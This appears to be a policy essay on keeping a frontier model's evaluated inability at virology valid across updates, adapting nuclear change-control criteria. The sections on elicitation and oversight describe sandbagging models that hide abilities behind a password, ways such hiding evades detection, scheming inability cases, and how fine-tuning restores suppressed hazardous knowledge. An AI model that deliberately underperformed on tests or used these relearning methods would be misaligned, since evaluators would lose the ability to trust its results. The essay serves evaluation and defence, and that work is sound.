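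If an AI system grades the written answers, the same version must grade both models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates to AI essay graders and could not show that the old and new versions were equivalent in any of the five cases. During the study, a provider restricted access to one of the older graders. The developer should therefore keep V1's original answers so a new grader can mark them again alongside the successor's.

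### What scores near guessing level hide

Two models that both score 25% on four-option questions may need very different amounts of training to learn the subject. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested partly trained language models on school mathematics and general knowledge. Many of the models scored no better than chance when prompted. After fine-tuning on the task, only the more advanced of these rose above chance. With more fine-tuning data, weaker models did too.

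They described the pattern with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

*L* is the model's average error in predicting text, *B* is the guessing score, *E* is the error level at which the ability starts to show, and *A* sets how fast the score then improves. Any model with an error above *E* scores *B*, however large the gap. Fine-tuning raises *E*, so weaker models can show the ability. A successor's error could therefore be much closer to *E* than its predecessor's while its benchmark score stays at *B*, and a small amount of further training would then be enough to bring out the ability.

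Finer measurements only partly solve the problem. Glarou and Jaggi measured the probability their models assigned to the correct answers to medical questions, which still varies when accuracy is stuck at chance. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are their results for models with about a billion parameters.

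| How the developer suppressed medicine | Error on medical answers, compared with an unfiltered model | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering out tokens | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering out documents, then unlearning | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering out documents, with active suppression during pretraining | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

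The unlearned model scored lowest before fine-tuning, but the actively suppressed model needed almost 14 times as many tokens to catch up. A reviewer who ranked the models by their initial scores would have chosen the model that relearned faster.

Even a technical change in the training software can cause this mistake. The software uses running averages of past adjustments to guide the next one. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When they used one set for both in a 224-million-parameter model, its error on medical text before fine-tuning was about three times as large, but the model needed a quarter less training to catch up. If a developer made that change between versions, the successor would look safer on the benchmark, but the suppressed ability would be easier to restore.

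### Sizing the relearning trial

In the relearning trial, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the successor on text about the missing subject, tests it at intervals and compares the results with the predecessor's.

A full trial of this kind does not take much computing. O'Brien and colleagues ran their 300-million-token trial four times on each model, and report about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Gathering hazardous text, keeping the retrained copies secure and paying experts to judge the results probably cost more than the computing. For a much larger model, computing would also be a significant expense.

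The trial must be long enough to detect the smallest drop in the number of tokens needed for relearning that would make the reviewer withdraw the credit. V1's score passed 30% somewhere between 200 and 250 million tokens. If the reviewer would withdraw the credit once a successor needed only half as many tokens as V1, the developer should train the successor on 125 million tokens, half of the higher figure, and show that its score is still below 30%. A trial of 10 million tokens would catch only a successor that needed about 95% fewer tokens than V1. The developer should set the length in tokens, not as a share of the successor's own training, because an attacker's supply of virology papers does not grow with the model.

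An unlearned model can show its weakness much sooner than a filtered one. Rathi and Radford found that an unlearned model's error fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while filtered models improved more gradually. The developer should therefore test often at the start, for example after 1, 3, 10 and 30 million tokens. If an unlearned model fails at 3 million, the developer can stop there.

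A successor may also fail to relearn because the developer trained it badly. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the training settings that restored each model fastest and repeated the fine-tuning with three random starting points. A developer should do the same and judge the successor by its fastest run, since an attacker would keep the best result. The developer should also repeat the trial on V1 with the same text and the same amount of searching, unless V1's original trial was identical.

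The choice of training text also matters. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that unlearned models could look robust when retrained only on permitted material, yet recover most of the forgotten content when the forgotten material was mixed in. The mixture brought back more than either kind of text alone. O'Brien and colleagues, however, found that adding encyclopedia text to their hazardous papers did not strengthen the attack. It is worth trying the forgotten material both alone and mixed with permitted text in short runs, then using the stronger option for the full length.

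A damaged model may fail to relearn an ability because it can no longer learn much of anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of a Llama model. Two unlearned versions recovered 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions. Others recovered little, only because their general behaviour had collapsed. The developer should test the successor's general ability before the trial, and could also train it on a harmless unfamiliar subject to check that it learns at a normal rate.

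### Elicitation for the new version

Using the predecessor's elicitation methods on both models keeps the comparison fair, but it may miss some of the successor's abilities, because the successor may have settings or skills that the predecessor lacked. The developer therefore also needs new elicitation methods for whatever has changed, such as the ability to reason at length or run code.

Testers should let the successor use these features fully, then repeat the tests with them switched off. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful. With reasoning on, the model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions. With reasoning off, the same model gave harmful answers to 42%. The fine-tuning had changed the model's inclinations. If a model lacks a capability, more reasoning is more likely to raise its score than lower it. In either case, testers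 can infer little about one setting from a result under another.

A harder problem is *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately does worse on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A second team tried to identify those models using prompts, transcripts and readings of the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly. After some training of the models, it classified two correctly.

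Training worked much better for bringing out hidden ability than for proving that a model had hidden it. Fine-tuning on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it also improved some honest models, which made them appear to have been sandbagging. This matters less for an inability credit, because the reviewer needs to know what the successor can do, not why it did badly before. The developer can fine-tune both V1 and the successor on a few correctly answered virology questions, exclude those questions from scoring, and apply the same margin to the results.

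The relearning trial does not replace this step. Taylor and colleagues found that training on other tasks did not bring out the hidden ability, so training on virology papers may not make a model answer virology questions honestly. Their result is limited because all the sandbagging models in the main exercise came from one Llama model, and a password may be easier to bypass than a model's own decision to underperform. They also found sandbagging harder to detect in models that had learned to imitate a weaker model. A student distilled from a credited teacher has had similar training, though nobody meant to deceive, so this step is particularly important for such a student.

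A model that guesses on 400 four-option questions will score below about 21% only one time in twenty, so a model that scores well below that probably recognises the right answers and avoids them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead. A score at guessing level therefore does not rule out deliberate underperformance, and testers should also check whether the model picks one option unusually often.

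### How small rises add up across versions

Suppose V1 scores 26% and each of five successors scores 3 points more than the one before. If the developer allows a true rise of up to 3 points and compares each version only with its predecessor, all five could pass, and the fifth would score 41%. If the developer compares every version with V1, the total rise must stay within 3 points, so the second successor fails at 32%.

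Medical researchers call this *biocreep*. Each new drug is not much worse than the last, but eventually doctors may be prescribing something little better than a placebo. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins partly on the trials that first compared the reference drug with a placebo. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* proposes using the same high-quality comparator throughout.

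Under the FDA's software guidance, manufacturers compare each modified device with the most recently cleared version, no matter how many smaller changes they have made since. This avoids the moving baseline of the nuclear rule. An inability credit should follow the FDA's rule, so the developer has to keep the last fully tested version in working order.

A successor that later passes a full retest can become the new point of comparison. The fixed threshold should stay where it was unless the reviewer accepts a new argument for moving it. If the threshold moved with each new point of comparison, the score could still creep upwards, even with a full retest at each step.

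Repeated testing still carries some risk even when the comparison is fixed. A version whose true rise is exactly 3 points has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer submitted five such versions and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 23%. A developer who expects many successors should use a stricter confidence level, such as 99%, and occasionally replace some of the questions, giving the new ones to V1 as well.

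### Results that require a full retest

The developer and the reviewer should agree on these conditions before testing begins.

| Part of the short test | Run a full retest if |
|---|---|
| Ancestry and data | The cause of the inability is missing, or nobody can establish whether it is there |
| Benchmark comparison | The upper bound on the rise exceeds the margin, or the successor's score plus its margin of error exceeds the fixed threshold |
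| Relearning trial | The successor crosses the threshold before the agreed number of tokens, or its general ability has fallen so far that the trial is uninformative |
| New elicitation | A new tool, setting or set of worked examples takes the successor over the margin or threshold, or its answers suggest deliberate underperformance |

If the model that should fail the comparison does not, the developer has to fix the test and rerun it before drawing any conclusion about the successor.

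A benchmark comparison can also fail to meet the margin because it had too few questions. The developer may then run one larger comparison, with the number of questions fixed beforehand. The developer must not keep adding questions until the upper bound falls below 3 points, because a developer who checks often enough will eventually pass by chance.

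## Sorting changes to a model: a worked case

A reviewer who judges many successor models needs a fixed set of questions to ask about each. The eight criteria in the nuclear rule are a reasonable place to start, because each describes a specific way a change can undermine an earlier safety finding.

Published schemes for sorting changes to AI are more general. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other AI with physical bodies, recommends analysing the impact of each safety-relevant change. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, while changes to core behaviour may need a renewed evaluation. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that US government agencies give notice and explain the expected effects when they make a "material" change to an AI system. Neither paper offers a way to tell whether a missing capability is still missing.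 The questions in the table adapt the nuclear criteria to AI models. Nobody seems to have published such an adaptation before, and no regulator or developer has tried this one.

### The eight criteria as questions

| Nuclear criterion | Question about the successor | Example of a "yes" for a successor of V1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. More frequent accident | Does the change make a known route to the capability easier? | Relearning virology takes far fewer tokens than it took V1 |
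| 2. More likely malfunction | Does it make the cause of the inability more likely to fail? | The filter lets through much more virology text |
| 3. Worse accident | If someone restored the capability, could the successor do more harm with it? | The successor is much better at planning experiments |
| 4. Worse malfunction | If the filter fails as often as before, will the successor learn more from what gets through? | A larger model learns more from each missed document |
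| 5. New type of accident | Does the change open a new route to the capability? | The developer adds a search tool |
| 6. Malfunction with a new result | Could the filter's failures teach the successor something the old tests do not cover? | Another model's answers contain practical laboratory advice, but the tests cover only facts |
| 7. Barrier limit exceeded or altered | Does the successor pass the credited threshold, or has the developer moved it? | The score plus its margin of error exceeds 30% |
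| 8. New method of evaluation | Has the developer switched to a method that reports less capability? | Testers no longer fine-tune the model to draw out what it knows |

If the evidence supports a "no" to all eight questions, the credit carries over unchanged. If any answer is "possibly", the developer runs the short test. If any answer is a clear "yes", the developer runs the full test again.

The nuclear rule allows minimal increases under its first four criteria. For questions 1 and 2, an increase can count as minimal if it stays within the short test's limits. The score can rise by up to 3 points over V1's, and relearning must take at least half as much effort as it did for V1. Questions 3 and 4 have no numerical limits, so the reviewer has to explain in words whether an increase is minimal.

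The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020) helps with question 5. It was written for plants that replace older controls with software. Under the guidance, an accident is of a new type if engineers need a new analysis to assess it, rather than a revision of an old one. Similarly, a route to a capability is new if testers have to design a new test for it. A search tool is a new route, while a better prompt usually is not.

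The guidance also gives an example in which a plant replaces the controls of two cooling units with digital ones that run identical software, so a single fault could stop both. An operator needs NRC approval for a change that removes independence the safety report relies on. V1's developer would create a similar weakness if it also used its training filter to screen users' requests. A virus missing from the blocklist would then get past both protections, and the answer to question 2 would be yes.

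The NRC's newer framework for reactors keeps the agency's old test for question 8. *Updating licensing-basis information and determining the need for NRC approval*, in the eCFR, repeats the rule on changes of method almost word for word.

### Five successors of V1

**A fine-tune for tone.** The developer fine-tunes V1 on 50 million tokens of customer-service conversations to make it sound friendlier. The conversations were all written by people and screened by the original filter, but they are a new source, so V1's record requires a review. Reviewers read everything the filter flagged and a random 1,000 of the remaining conversations, and found no biology in the random sample. Biology therefore probably makes up less than 0.3% of the text, or 150,000 tokens, compared with the 20 million that would trigger a review. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were almost the same size as V1 and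 withstood training on about six times as much harmless text.

The answer to all eight questions is no, so the credit carries over without a test, and the developer can make this decision alone. The reviewer would reverse the decision if it turned out that an unfiltered model had written some of the conversations, or if later updates took the total biology text over 20 million tokens.

**Continued training on newer text.** The developer trains V1 on 20 billion tokens of recent web pages, books and code, using the same filter. Sampling suggests that the filter missed about 4 million tokens of hazardous text. V1 still scored below its threshold after training on 200 million tokens of virology papers, and 4 million is only 2% of that. But the new text reaches the 20-million-token trigger for review if just 0.1% of it is ordinary biology. Recent web pages also include text written by other AI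 models, which is another reason for review.

The answer to questions 1, 2 and 6 is "possibly", so the developer runs the short test, even though none of this shows that the inability has gone. V1's 1,000 test questions are slightly too few. Even if both models scored 26%, the upper bound on the rise would be 3.2 points, above the 3-point margin. The developer therefore has to write more test questions or compare the two models' answers question by question.

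If the successor passes, the developer can keep the credit, subject to an outside audit. Failing any part of the test would reverse the decision, as would discovering later that the filter had missed far more than the sample suggested, perhaps because its blocklist predates the names of newly discovered viruses.

**A retrained model with 30 times the data.** The developer trains a new model from random parameters on 30 trillion tokens. With the same filter and similar text, about 30 times as much virology gets through, so the answer to question 2 is yes. V1's test results also came from a model with different parameters. The reviewer withdraws the credit and requires a full retest, and an outside evaluator should approve the result before anyone relies on it.

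The developer could argue for a short test instead if it kept the model the same size and improved the filter enough to offset the extra data. For web pages, that would mean cutting the miss rate from 5% to about 0.17%. To show that rate at the usual 95% confidence level, the developer would have to run the filter on about 1,800 pages known to be hazardous without missing one.

**A student distilled from V1.** The developer trains a smaller model, starting from random parameters, to imitate V1's answers. The evidence is the random seed, from which an auditor can regenerate the starting parameters, and logs showing that every prompt and any accompanying text went through V1's filter. The student has had no obvious source of virology knowledge, but a smaller model may need a different amount of training to learn the subject. The developer therefore runs the short test, including a relearning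 trial on the student itself, and can decide on the result subject to audit. If the student turned out to have started as a downloaded model trained on unfiltered text, the reviewer would require a full retest.

**A student distilled from an unfiltered model.** The developer trains another fresh student on answers from a stronger, unfiltered model and sells it as V1's replacement. The teacher is a new route to the capability, so the answer to question 5 is yes. V1's credit does not carry over, even if the student also scores 26%. After filtering the teacher's answers, measuring the filter's miss rate on them and completing a full retest, the developer can ask an outside evaluator for a new credit. If V1 itself were the student, a short test might be enough.

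### How well the nuclear comparison holds

Training can alter every parameter of a model at once, whereas engineers can replace a pump without changing the rest of the plant. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators, 2024) suggests building AI from separate modules, partly so that engineers can isolate a fault in one of them. A research report for the UK regulator, the ONR, warns that even changing the order of the training data has unpredictable effects, so testers would have to repeat their tests on each version.

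Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measured how far such effects spread. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 medical exam questions and compared its answers with the original's on multiple-choice questions from eleven fields. Fine-tuning changed 22.1% of the answers to medical questions and 9.9% of the rest. Running the original model again with the questions grouped differently changed only 0.7%. In another experiment, they taught the model to file science and technology news under business. About 90% of the answers that changed were unrelated to classifying news. The model had partly learned to choose option C, which stood for business in the training examples.

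A reviewer therefore shouldn't carry a credit over merely because an update is supposed to be about something else. In Usama and Qadir's tests, a description of an update's subject was little better than chance at predicting which other answers would change.

The results are less of a problem for a credit based on the cause of an inability. The medical update changed 7.7% of the non-medical answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but accuracy on those questions rose by only 1.1 points. A tone update might likewise change which of V1's guesses about virology are right without teaching it any virology.

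Usama and Qadir also trained the updated model to keep its predecessor's answers on a sample of ordinary prompts, which cut the unintended changes three- to sevenfold in updates like the medical one. They could then certify, from a few hundred to a few thousand further prompts, that an update had changed at most 5% of answers outside its declared subject. This certificate isn't an inability credit, because the 5% could include every question about virology. It also works only when the model chooses between options. In open-ended chat, rerunning the unchanged model altered the substance of 11–21% of its replies, and no update qualified.

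Nuclear baselines are less exact than they look, which weakens the further objection that plant engineers can compare a change with known risks. The three nuclear regulators acknowledge that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. But plant engineers typically have no figures for how likely a malfunction is either, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance, so they judge new digital equipment by its design, the quality of its development and its operating history. The NRC's own advisory committee also found insufficient justification for the NRC's allowance of a tenth of the remaining dose margin, although both the staff and the industry had agreed to the figure.

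The objection is stronger when applied to the size of the harm. Scientists understand how a radiation dose relates to injury far better than anyone understands how a virology score relates to the danger of an attack. Questions 3 and 4 are therefore the weakest part of the adaptation.

A retrained model resembles a new plant more than a modified one, which is why the model with 30 times the data needs a full retest. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), evaluators can often reuse task definitions and scoring procedures, but claims about a model's outputs need new evidence once the model has changed materially. The developer can therefore reuse V1's questions, threshold and relearning procedure in the retest.

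*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) suggests treating the expected accuracy of a regularly retrained system as a property of its training recipe, because testing one version does not show how accurate the next will be. A developer could seek an inability credit for a recipe on the same reasoning, but would have to train several models with that recipe and test them.

The hardest objection to answer is that the nuclear rule, as the eCFR text states, applies only to license holders, whose baseline the NRC has already accepted. Most AI developers have no license to amend. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, are closer to the nuclear rule. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that a provider needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, if it changes the system's purpose or makes an unplanned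 change that affects compliance. The Act exempts changes to a learning system if the provider specified them in the original assessment. But these obligations do not apply until December 2027. In the United States, *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) reports that new guidance for banks leaves out generative and agentic AI, and that supervisors have no template for controlling changes to agentic systems.

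Without a license, the force of an inability credit depends on who accepted the original evidence. An outside auditor or a major customer can withdraw its acceptance. If the developer granted the credit to itself, it would also be asking itself for approval, and the eight questions would be only an internal checklist.

### Who should decide

Developers can fairly argue that outsiders are too slow. Xiaofei Zhao writes in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* that a certification process that takes several years cannot work for systems that receive new models weekly or even daily.

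Outside review also takes a lot of work, and reviewers know less about the model than its developer does. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. Six people spent about four person-months on a single round of review. They could not tell from the published argument whether it covered only the model or also its tools and memory.

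Yet the review also shows why a developer should not always make the final decision, since a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to overlook gaps in its own assessment. The team found that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" and had not ruled out deliberate underperformance on its tests. It saw the test results as moderate evidence that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weak evidence that the model lacked the underlying abilities in real use.

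Barrett and colleagues also questioned how long the argument would stay valid. According to the model card, Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test are also below the corresponding danger level. The reviewers object that the company is actively developing some of the abilities being tested, because they make its products more useful. This matters less for a designed inability, since V1's developer is not trying to teach its models virology. But it may well be trying to make them better at ordinary biology, which gives it a motive to loosen the filter.

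An honest developer can also misclassify a change or fail to notice it, as Edison did at San Onofre. Prior approval guards against both problems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could eventually authorise potentially high-risk models based on independent tests, and require more tests or safeguards if the results were unsatisfactory.

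Requiring approval for every tone update would delay routine work for little benefit. It makes more sense for full retests and new credits, which are less frequent and carry more risk. A workable division would be:

| Decision | Who decides | Records | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the credit over as it stands | The developer | Written answers to the eight questions, the training data and the filter log | An auditor re-examines a random sample of decisions |
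| Carry it over after a short test | Developer staff who do not answer for the release date | The same records, plus pass marks set before training and all test results, including failures | An auditor repeats some of the tests with different questions |
| Restore it after a full retest, or grant a new one | An outside evaluator or regulator, before anyone relies on the credit | A complete new baseline record | The evaluator chooses the elicitation methods and can fine-tune the model |

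The developer should fix the terms of a decision before it knows the result. In Usama and Qadir's method, developers publish a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of an update's declared scope before training begins. V1's developer could do the same for its planned data and pass marks, and an auditor could later confirm that nobody had altered them. Failed versions also belong in the file. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* notes that the FDA recommends recording, but not implementing, a modification that fails its acceptance criteria. If the developer kept only the successes, an auditor could not tell that the released version was the fifth attempt.

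Software can keep some of these records up to date. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) proposes listing the exact versions of everything used to produce each piece of evidence, so that a program can find evidence that a change has made obsolete. Zhao's system attaches machine-readable safety claims to data and models, and automatically blocks any release that does not meet the developer's policy.

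But a program cannot assume that a claim about the data also holds for the model. Zhao gives the example of a dataset that contains no personal information. After training, the developer has to replace that yes-or-no claim with a measurement of how well the model resists revealing what it has memorised. Similarly, filtering the data does not establish that the model lacks virology knowledge until someone has tested a model made with that filter.

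*Clear, Compelling Arguments* warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms a decision. Auditors need to guard against this, for example by running the filter on a sample of the training data instead of accepting a statement that the developer ran it.

Random checks are better at finding repeated misclassification than isolated mistakes. If an auditor re-examines one change in ten at random, the chance of catching a single misclassified change is 10%, while the chance of catching at least one of 14 misclassified changes is about 77%. The auditor should also choose some changes deliberately, such as those with new data sources, and include changes that the developer thought too minor to evaluate.

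### Models that keep learning

These procedures assume that a model stays the same between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant whose parameters change as users accept or correct its suggestions. After six months of conversations with security researchers, it might contain much more knowledge of how to exploit software flaws than the version evaluators tested. An ordinary chatbot's memory feature, by contrast, looks up stored information without changing the parameters.

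In January 2026, the Initiative thought large-scale continual learning was still some way off for leading models. By November, Usama and Qadir were writing that developers increasingly train deployed models on their own users' traffic.

Continual learning would undermine two assumptions in V1's record. The credit does not cover V1's use of hazardous text that a user pastes in. That exclusion is tolerable if the text affects only one conversation, but a model that learned from the conversation could pass the knowledge on to other users. The record also depends on customers being unable to fine-tune V1, and continual learning would let them do so gradually.

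Suppose V1 learned from 100 million tokens of conversation a day and 0.05% of them concerned biology. It would reach the 20-million-token trigger after 400 days. If a virology laboratory then signed up and added a million biology tokens a day, 20 million would accumulate in 19 days, and a yearly review would come far too late.

The Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, logging what it learns, keeping the parts that learn separate from those that govern safety, and replacing one-off approval with continuous monitoring. It considers none of these methods fully developed. Drift limits are hard to sustain over many updates because the permitted changes add up. With Usama and Qadir's certificates, a limit of 5% per update guarantees nothing after 20 updates.

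Logging is more useful for a designed inability, because it lets the developer control what the model learns. The developer could run V1's filter over each conversation before the model learns from it, and count the biology text that remains. After every 5 million tokens of that text, the developer could freeze a copy of the model, treat it as a successor and run the short test against V1. If the copy failed, the developer would go back to the last copy that passed. The developer could also limit how much any one account can teach the model. This would make it harder for an attacker to supply the 200 million or more tokens of virology papers that V1 needed to cross its threshold.

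The Initiative also hopes that researchers will learn to check whether the internal mechanisms behind a model's refusals survive each update. Such checks would help less with V1, which never learned virology, because monitors would have to detect new knowledge without knowing where in the model to look.

Some developers may want each customer's copy to learn separately. This would soon produce thousands of successors, too many to test individually. The frozen model the copies start from could keep its inability credit, but each copy should lose the credit once it begins to learn, unless the developer can show that strict limits on its training data keep it within the tested range. Until the developer can show this, it would have to rely on safeguards around the copies.
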